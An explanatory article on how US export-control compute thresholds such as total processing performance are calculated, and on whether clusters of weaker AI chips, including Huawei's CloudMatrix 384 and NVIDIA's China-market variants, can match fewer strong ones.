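# Setting AI compute thresholds that hold when many weaker chips are combined

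## What does a compute threshold count?

A compute threshold is a level of computing power, or of computation, above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. "Compute" is the AI industry's word for the computing capacity used to build and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised processors called AI chips. The best-known thresholds are in US export controls, which since October 2022 have required companies to get a licence to sell AI chips above a certain performance to China. Other thresholds apply to the hardware in a data center or to the total number of calculations used to train one model.

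Every threshold needs a counting unit, which is whatever the rule measures and adds up. If the unit is a single chip, a buyer can stay under the limit on each chip and make up the difference by buying more chips. How well that works depends partly on engineering and partly on what else the law adds up.

### Why regulators count hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and such a site is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and others can measure and report a chip's capacity.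 Very few firms can make chips, because a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits.

The expense also helps, because few buyers can spend enough to build the largest AI data centers, and fewer still can do it quietly. These data centers cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The hub is a public database that tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits.

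Models generally become more capable as developers train them with more computation, with occasional surprising leaps. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that this makes training compute a workable first guess at risk. Because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and some dangers do not depend on scale at all, they treat a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a small specialised system, such as one built for military use, could do serious harm on little hardware. They also warn that controls give people a reason to divert chips or evade the rules.

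Governments have their own reasons, which are mostly military. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, explains the US reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wants to keep advanced chips and supercomputers from helping China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including through AI models trained on those chips.

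### From chip to data center

The chip is the smallest unit that AI hardware rules normally count. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's product page lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a maximum power draw of 700 watts, about that of a small microwave oven. The largest AI models do not fit into 80 gigabytes, which is one reason chips work in groups.

A node is one server, usually holding several AI chips joined by very fast links. The DGX H100 is typical. According to NVIDIA's manual, it has eight H100 chips, which exchange data with one another at 900 gigabytes per second, and eight network cards for connecting to other machines.

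A cluster is a set of nodes networked so that they can work on one task. NVIDIA sells a design for these too. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Reference Architecture* builds clusters out of "scalable units" of 32 DGX H100 servers, so one unit holds 256 chips, and a customer who wants a bigger cluster adds more units. The links between servers are slower than the links inside them: NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies a network running at 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes. (The 900 gigabytes inside the server counts traffic in both directions, so the fair comparison is about 450 to 50.)

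A facility is a data center site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest by electrical capacity in November 2026 was the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's capacity figures are outside estimates, and it expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

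A facility and a cluster can have different boundaries. An operator can divide one site among several customers or run many unrelated jobs on it at once, as Epoch AI notes. A cluster can also extend beyond one site. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They add that in AI the parts usually sit together because long-distance communication is inefficient. Legal definitions of a cluster set still other boundaries.

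### Speed, stock and total computation

Computer engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures the rate at which hardware performs it. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters here because rules exist for both.

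Pistillo and colleagues compare the computation spent on a model to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed. A law can limit either of these, or it can limit the number of chips, which we can compare to the number of cars in the garage.

The oldest kind of limit in AI export control is on the speed of a single device. The US entry for AI chips, 3A090, applies to chips whose performance reaches certain levels. A chip's classification is the same whether the customer orders one or fifty thousand.

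Some thresholds count the combined computing power of many chips. The United States added one on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply controlled chips if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million on the scale described below, at one data center or across several linked ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from renting abroad the chips they may not import.

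The third kind of limit applies to the computation used for one model, whatever the hardware. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's legislature passed a bill with the same figure in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted that year, also sets a threshold for training computation.

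The three are only loosely connected. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so a single one would need some 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them, the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the Colossus 1 data center in September 2024, would need about twelve days. (Both figures assume that the chips run continuously at full speed, which they never do.) A developer can therefore reach the same training total with many chips for a short time or fewer for longer, and with fast chips or slow ones, so knowing the speed of each chip helps very little in determining the total.

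### How the US rule scores a chip

US export law turns a chip's speed into a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The text of entry 3A090, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

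MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models' computation consists largely of this step. The industry counts it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips can usually handle shorter numbers faster, often twice as fast when the length halves, so without a correction, the score would depend on the manufacturer's choice of number format. Multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

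For the H100, there is a trap in the published figures. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP16, the 16-bit floating-point format. That number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet says that speeds are half as high without it, and the export rule counts the speed without it. Half of 1,979 is about 990. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so only the bit length remains:

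990 × 16 = 15,840

The 8-bit format gives the same score because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. In the 64-bit format, which scientists use for simulations, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a lower score of 4,288. When the scores differ between formats, the rule uses the highest.

The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers some chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and others with at least 1,600, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 meets none of these tests.

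The formula contains an aggregation rule, which determines what is added together before the total is compared with the threshold. The rule adds up all the processing units on a chip, so a designer cannot escape the limit by splitting the chip into many small units. But it does not add chips together, so eight H100s in one server count as eight separate scores of 15,840.

To compare larger systems, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, or 15,840 TPP. The unit is a convention. The H100 is no longer a leading product, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The facility figure below is Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle in June 2025, when it was the largest facility in the world by computing capacity. In H100-equivalents,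 the four levels compare as follows.

| Level | Example | H100-equivalents | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | 1 | 15,840 |
| Node | DGX H100 | 8 | 126,720 |
| Cluster | One SuperPOD unit | 256 | about 4.06 million |
| Facility | New Carlisle, June 2025 | about 300,000 | about 4.8 billion |

On this scale the new American limit of 12 million TPP comes to about 758 H100s, or three SuperPOD units.

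How data centers compare depends on the unit used to measure them. New Carlisle ranks first by electrical power, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) names Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which draws less power, as the largest AI data center by computing capacity. The Chinese company Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts for AI. That is about 30% of the power of Colossus 2, but the campus has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips are weaker than NVIDIA's and do less work per watt. A limit in megawatts would make the two sites look much closer in size than a limit in TPP would.

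Most of the world's AI hardware is also outside giant data centers. In July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large data centers, in operation or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts that at roughly 27% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide. Whatever the exact share, a rule that applied only to the largest sites would leave out many chips.

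### A thousand chips below the limit

Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 1,500, which gives it a little under a tenth of the H100's speed. The US entry does not cover this chip at any performance density, because the lowest TPP figure in the entry is 1,600.

Suppose a customer buys 1,000 of them. Their combined score is 1.5 million TPP, which divided by 15,840 is about 95 H100-equivalents, or nearly twelve DGX H100 servers. The eight H100s in each of those servers need a licence for China, but none of the 1,000 small chips does. A customer with enough money and electricity could buy and run a million of the small chips, which on paper would have almost the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

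The 12-million-TPP limit on data centers may not close the gap. Eight thousand 1,500-TPP chips would add up to 12 million TPP, but the licence requirement that Morrison Foerster describes applies to chips and computers that the export rules already control individually. A data center that held only 1,500-TPP chips would contain nothing the requirement covers.

TPP is a theoretical peak, and adding up the peaks of a thousand chips assumes that they lose no time passing data to one another. In practice they do lose time, and how much depends on the links between them, their memory and the kind of work. The 95 H100-equivalents are therefore an upper bound. The remaining questions are how much of that total the customer could use and what a rule would have to count to cover it.

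## How can many weaker chips do the work of fewer strong ones?

To get close to 95 H100s' worth of work from 1,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500, their owner has to split one job into 1,000 parts, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another chip's results.

Some AI work needs little communication between groups of chips. A company that runs a finished model for millions of users can put a separate copy on each group and send each request to a group that is free, because the copies don't need to exchange anything. Training is harder to divide because all the chips are changing the same model.

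### Dividing up a training run

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and calculate a correction for each parameter, called a gradient. They then update the parameters before starting the next step. Engineers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

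The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the chips average their gradients. This requires sending a lot of data, one number per parameter, but it happens only once per step, and the chips can send the first gradients while they calculate the rest.

Data parallelism on its own works only if the model fits on one chip. A parameter commonly takes up about 16 bytes during training, because the chip also has to store its gradient and some running averages. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold at most about 5 billion parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion, so engineers have to split the model across chips as well as the batch.

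Pipeline parallelism splits the model between its layers, the stages that data passes through in order. Each chip handles a few consecutive layers and sends its results to the next chip. The messages are fairly small and go only to a neighbour. However, the last chip sits idle until the first results reach it. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding the batch through in smaller pieces. With 8 chips and 32 pieces, each chip is idle for 7 of every 39 time slots, or about 18% of the time.

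Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Computing a layer mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and each chip takes a slice of each table. The chips must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. This usually takes two exchanges per layer on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. At that rate, a model with 100 layers needs 400 exchanges for every piece of the batch, and the chips spend much of the time during these exchanges waiting.

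Expert parallelism spreads the experts in a "mixture-of-experts" model over many chips. Experts are alternative blocks within a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token. At each of these layers, the chips must send every token's data to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back.

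| Type | What each chip holds | What the chips send | How often | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model | Gradients | Once per step | Moderate |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Results at the cut, to a neighbour | Once per piece of the batch, each way | Moderate |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | Fastest |
| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens' data, to many chips | Twice per expert layer, each way | Very fast |

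Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism, and the speed of the links between chips determines where each kind is used. A Huawei technical paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), notes that many operators confine tensor and expert parallelism to a single server because the network between servers is too slow for either. Data and pipeline parallelism can run between servers.

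In a DGX H100 server, the links between chips are about nine times as fast as the links to other servers. Newer systems have a similar drop in speed, but at the edge of a larger group of chips. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all 72 send at once. Each chip can send 100 gigabytes per second to other racks, according to Epoch AI. Engineers call a group of chips joined by these fast links a scale-up domain.

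Weaker chips make it harder to divide a model. If they have less memory, the model has to be cut into more pieces, and eventually the pieces no longer fit inside one scale-up domain.

### When the links set the pace

A weak system can replace a strong one if it does at least as much useful computation per second:

number of weak chips × peak speed × utilisation ≥ number of strong chips × peak speed × utilisation

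Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips deliver in practice. Well-run training jobs typically reach 35 to 50%. Meta reached 38 to 43% when training Llama 3.1 405B.

Suppose that the 95 H100s run at 40% and the small chips only at 30%. The buyer then needs about 1,330 small chips instead of 1,000, which is a nuisance but no more than that. The real difficulty is that utilisation is not a fixed property of a chip, and it can fall as the buyer adds more chips. A simple model of one training step shows why:

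computing time = 6 × parameters × tokens per step ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation while computing)

communication time = data that each chip sends per step ÷ speed of its link

The 6 is a standard approximation, since each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The step takes as long as the slower of computation and communication if the chips can do both at the same time, and the sum of the two times if they can't.

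A model with 4 billion parameters is small enough to train with data parallelism alone if each small chip has as much memory as an H100. If each training step uses one million tokens, it needs 6 × 4 billion × 1 million operations, or 2.4 × 10^16. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 performs about 94 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips complete the step's computation in 0.64 seconds.

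The gradients take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the usual method of averaging, each chip sends about twice that, 16 gigabytes, however many chips there are. Here is how the step works out if the chips can overlap the two tasks perfectly:

| Chips | Link per chip | Computing time | Communication time | Step time | Overall utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 GB/s | 0.64 s | 0.32 s | 0.64 s | 40% |
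| 1,000 | 5 GB/s | 0.64 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 8% |
| 2,000 | 5 GB/s | 0.32 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 4% |

With fast links, communication doesn't slow the chips. With links a tenth as fast, the step takes five times as long, and the second thousand chips add no throughput because utilisation halves when the number of chips doubles. At that link speed, no number of chips will satisfy the substitution condition. In this example, bandwidth sets the limit below 25 gigabytes per second, and chip speed sets it above that.

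One way around this is to use more tokens per step, which adds computation without adding gradients. Five million tokens would balance the two times again on the slow links. But a model gains less and less from very large batches, so beyond some point the extra computation is mostly wasted.

Grouping the chips also shortens the exchange. In the H100 cluster, the eight chips in each server can first combine their gradients over the fast internal links, so each network card carries only an eighth of the data. By this arithmetic, the whole exchange takes about 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds for the small chips on a flat network of 50 gigabytes per second.

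In the first row of the table, each small chip has a network link as fast as an H100's but less than a tenth of its computing power, so matching the H100s' total computing power takes about ten times as many full-speed links. Networking is therefore much of the cost of replacing strong chips with weak ones.

### Huawei's 384-chip machine

Huawei has built the main real example. US export rules have cut the company off from the most advanced chip factories, so its individual chips cannot match NVIDIA's. In March 2025 it launched a system that joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips in one scale-up domain. Huawei rents out a version called the CloudMatrix 384 through its cloud service. It is usually compared with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips.

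The 910C is more powerful than the small chips in the example above. Its TPP is about 12,000, two and a half times the main US limit of 4,800. But it is less than a third as fast as the Blackwell chips in the NVL72, so Huawei set out to make up the difference by using more chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit speed, per chip | 0.75 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s |
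| 16-bit speed, whole system | 289 to 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 49 TB | about 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s |
| Fast link per chip, each way | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power | 4.1 times the NVL72's | – |

(A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read their own memory.)

The power ratio comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The NVL72's speed comes from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

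Huawei's CloudMatrix can meet the substitution condition at lower utilisation than the NVL72. Since 180 is 62% of 289, it matches the NVL72 as long as its utilisation is at least 62% as high. If the NVL72 runs at 40% utilisation, the CloudMatrix needs only 25%.

Its links help make that plausible. A 910C's fast link has less than half the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip's, but the 910C also computes more slowly. For each trillion operations per second, the Huawei chip can send about 0.53 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.36 for the NVIDIA chip. Huawei's paper reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, so engineers can spread tensor and expert parallelism across all 384 chips.

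This network is expensive to build and run. Copper cables are too short to connect 16 racks, so Huawei used optical links. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in each system. NVIDIA announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022, then dropped it because the optics were too expensive, used too much power and made the system unreliable. Per operation, the CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much power as the NVL72. Patel and colleagues think China can accept this because it has plenty of electricity and is short of chips.

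A CloudMatrix costs about $8.2 million, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference page on Ascend hardware. An NVL72 would have to sell for about $5.1 million to cost as much per unit of 16-bit speed. Its 72 chips alone probably cost much less than that. They would come to $2.9 million at the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for a B300, a newer Blackwell chip.

The published speeds for the Huawei system differ, most likely because of differences in the number of working cores on each chip. Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gave the total as "up to 300 PFLOPS". Huawei's technical paper lists 752 trillion operations per second for one 910C, or 289 petaFLOP/s for 384 chips.

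CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculated the operations per second of Huawei's previous chip, the 910B, by multiplying 8,704 operations per clock cycle per core by the number of cores and the clock speed. A 910C contains two pieces of silicon. With 24 cores on each and a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz, the same as one version of the 910B, the formula gives almost exactly 752 trillion. With 25 cores on each, it gives 783 trillion, or 301 petaFLOP/s for the system. The 24-core count is inferred from this arithmetic, but CSET believes that Huawei did cut one version of the 910B from 25 cores to 24.

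A figure of about 230 petaFLOP/s also circulates, without a clear origin. The formula gives 241 for chips with 20 cores on each piece, the fewest CSET found in the 910B series, so a system of lower-grade chips would come close to that figure. CSET also found that Huawei had changed how it counted between generations by including smaller "vector" units it had previously left out. A regulator who relied on manufacturers' figures would face both problems.

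Comparing one Huawei system with one NVIDIA rack also has a basic weakness, because operators can use more than one rack. Two NVL72s have a combined speed of 360 petaFLOP/s, well above the CloudMatrix's, and use about half as much power.

### Bigger systems from slower chips

By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip systems, according to Lockwood, and its next chip, the Ascend 950, had entered commercial use. Even the best version of the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, performing 547 trillion operations per second against 752 trillion, and its TPP is about 8,750. Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the silicon, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect and the 950 depends more on Chinese factories. The 950 does support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C does not.

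Huawei compensated for its weaker chips by building a larger system around them. It designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for up to 8,192 chips, with a total speed of 8,000 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The version shown in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to TMTPost's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). Customers outside China have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Other Chinese companies are building large systems too. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes one from Sugon with 100,000 AI processor cards.

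At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other. Epoch AI instead describes a hierarchy with 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the system. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte per second per chip in each direction, but this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links, which may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much bandwidth remains between distant chips.

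The next system in the line, the Atlas 960E, uses up to 4,096 chips, half as many as its predecessor, for the same total 8-bit performance. It also replaces about 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units. Faster chips therefore help a lot even when a company relies on using many of them.

Training results on Ascend chips are mixed, and they come mostly from older generations. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. Epoch AI cites this as an example of the weakness of CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, which is far less mature than NVIDIA's.

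Huawei has trained its own 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on Ascend chips. A Huawei-led team also claims to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of text, so it is a less demanding test than training a model from the start. TMTPost repeats a stronger claim, that the 384-chip system is the only one of its kind in China to have trained a leading model, but does not name the model.

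### Can more chips always close the gap?

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones. On a podcast in 2026 he asked why China could not "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together", given how cheap its energy is. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies by comparing two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, with the best of them packed into a few data centers. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, most of them weak. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of leading models, because Huaweiopolis would fall behind in number formats, memory bandwidth and networking.

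One weakness of TPP is that it doesn't count a chip's extra speed on shorter numbers. If a model works well with 4-bit numbers, a chip that supports them can do twice as much work as its TPP suggests. The ranking of the two systems above therefore depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the CloudMatrix leads the NVL72 by 289 petaFLOP/s to 180. In 4-bit arithmetic, the NVL72 reaches about 720, while the CloudMatrix has to use 8-bit integers instead and reaches about 580.

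Memory bandwidth is a weaker objection, at least for Huawei's chips, because bandwidth adds up across chips just as speed does. ChinaTalk compares single chips, and a 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, against 8 for a Blackwell chip. But relative to its 16-bit speed, the 910C has about a third more bandwidth than the Blackwell chip, and the CloudMatrix as a whole has about twice the total bandwidth of the NVL72.

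Networking matters most for training. ChinaTalk argues that communication eventually dominates, so each added chip contributes less and finally nothing. The step-time model shows the same pattern when links are slow, but the effect depends on the links and the batch size, and a buyer can pay for better links. The two imaginary countries also differ in more than chip strength. Some of Huaweiopolis's disadvantage comes from its choice to scatter its best chips across several clusters and to include repurposed general-purpose hardware in its stock.

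The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reached a very different result for another pair of chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares the B300 with the B30A, a chip that NVIDIA was reportedly planning for the Chinese market. The B30A would have one piece of processor silicon where the B300 has two, four stacks of memory instead of eight, half the speed and about half the price. A cluster with the same total speed and memory bandwidth would need twice as many chips. IFP estimated how this would change each part of the cost:

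| | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Cost with B30As, relative to B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 times |
| Networking | 19% | 2 times |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 times |

IFP expected an eight-chip B30A server to sell for 55% of the price of a B300 server, so the two needed to replace one B300 server would cost 10% more. Networking costs double because they grow with the number of chips. The weighted total is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 1.24, which IFP rounds to "about 20% more".

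These figures are rough because nobody outside NVIDIA knew the chip's real specifications, and IFP took the server prices and power use from an older pair of NVIDIA chips. The energy estimate looks optimistic, since half the silicon would probably need about half the power. That would put the energy cost at 1.0 times and the total at 1.26 times, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

A larger assumption is that both clusters would have the same utilisation. This is reasonable for these two chips because the B30A is essentially half a B300, with the same balance between speed and memory bandwidth and presumably the same software and number formats. Utilisation then cancels out of the substitution condition, leaving the price of extra equipment. The assumption is weaker for an Ascend 910C, which differs from a Blackwell chip in almost all of these respects, and the DeepSeek episode suggests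 that software problems alone can stop a training run.

The two cases also differ in supply. Huang's argument requires China to have four or ten times as many chips, but it makes fewer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. To match NVIDIA's total computing power with its current mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 26 times as many.

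A threshold on exported chips is closer to IFP's example than to ChinaTalk's. The weaker chip comes from NVIDIA or a similar company, which has access to the best factories and a strong incentive to make the chip as useful as the limit allows. The company can keep the good memory, fast links and mature software, and reduce only what the rule measures.

IFP's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what substitution would cost. If a chip had a tenth of the B300's performance, price and power use, servers and energy for a cluster with the same total performance would cost the same, but networking would cost ten times as much. The whole cluster would cost about 2.7 times as much as one built from B300s. Most companies would not pay that, but a government might. The estimate assumes that every small chip has a full-speed link. If the rule also limited links to a tenth of that speed, they could be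 as slow as the 5-gigabyte links in the earlier example, where the second thousand chips added nothing.

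## Why has the United States kept changing its per-chip limits?

The first US limit on AI chips, set in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it both scored at least 4,800 for speed, on a scale nearly identical to TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Since then the government has dropped the data-rate test, added one based on the area of the silicon, restricted one chip by letter, and relaxed its licensing policy for chips much faster than that one. The government made several of these changes because NVIDIA had designed chips to fit just under the limits.

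### Fast chips with slower links

Chips that met both tests in 2022 were powerful and easy to combine. Kendler (2022), the official in charge of the policy, said in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that the government had drawn the rule narrowly to spare ordinary trade. The two thresholds almost exactly match NVIDIA's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second.

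Because the rule applied only to chips that met both tests, NVIDIA could keep a chip's full speed by slowing its links. About a month later, it was offering Chinese customers the A800. A Chinese distributor listed the A800's chip-to-chip data rate as 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The Bureau of Industry and Security had written the rule to include chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but an NVIDIA spokesperson said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test (Euronews, 2022).

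NVIDIA did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. DeepSeek's engineers describe the changes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). NVIDIA cut the speed of the links inside a server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, and reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which hardly matter for AI. On 16-bit numbers the H800 was as fast as the H100, so its TPP was still 15,840. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

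The slower links between chips within each server forced DeepSeek to change how it divided the work. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because it requires chips to exchange data several times in every layer. They used pipeline parallelism instead, with a schedule that lets chips compute while data is in transit. Connections between servers were no slower than usual, since each server had eight network cards running at 400 gigabits per second, the same as a standard DGX H100.

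By late 2023, Chinese companies were training models on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware. As in the earlier step-time example, slower links add no time to a training step as long as the chips can finish exchanging data while they compute.

### Adding a limit on density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) came to a similar view, concluding that some chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it removed the data-rate test, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. It also added a test of performance density, a chip's TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), was to "preempt future workarounds". (In one reply to public comments, the bureau wrote that it had kept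 the data-rate test, but the revised entry does not contain one.)

Only logic silicon with non-planar transistors (typically the 16-nanometre generation and later) counts towards the area. CSET notes that this includes the small, fast memories built into that silicon but not the separate memory stacks beside it.

The rule sorts data center chips into two groups, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The legal bands overlap slightly, so the table divides them so that each chip fits in only one row. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

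| TPP | Performance density | Group | To export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Notification |

Under the 2023 rule, the bureau would by default refuse a licence for China. For a chip that needed only notification, the exporter told the bureau about the sale in advance, and the government had 25 days to decide whether to allow it or require a licence.

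The bureau explained that the density test was meant to stop Chinese buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be as powerful together as restricted ones. It works because dividing a chip into smaller chips reduces the TPP of each piece but leaves the density unchanged. For n equal pieces:

(TPP ÷ n) ÷ (area ÷ n) = TPP ÷ area

The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same and all four chips would need a licence.

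The density test only applies down to a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in the entry. If the designer split the H100 into nine pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,760 and need a licence. With ten pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,584 and be free to export. The test therefore raised the number of pieces needed to escape the rule from four to ten, making the workaround more expensive but leaving it legal.

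The bureau could have lowered the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips, regardless of density. CSET explains that this would have caught discontinued data center chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. For example, NVIDIA's V100, a data center chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000, so a flat limit of 1,600 would have covered it. But its density is only about 2.5, and at that density the 2023 rule covers only chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. Density separates old chips from new ones because newer factories fit more computing power into the same area.

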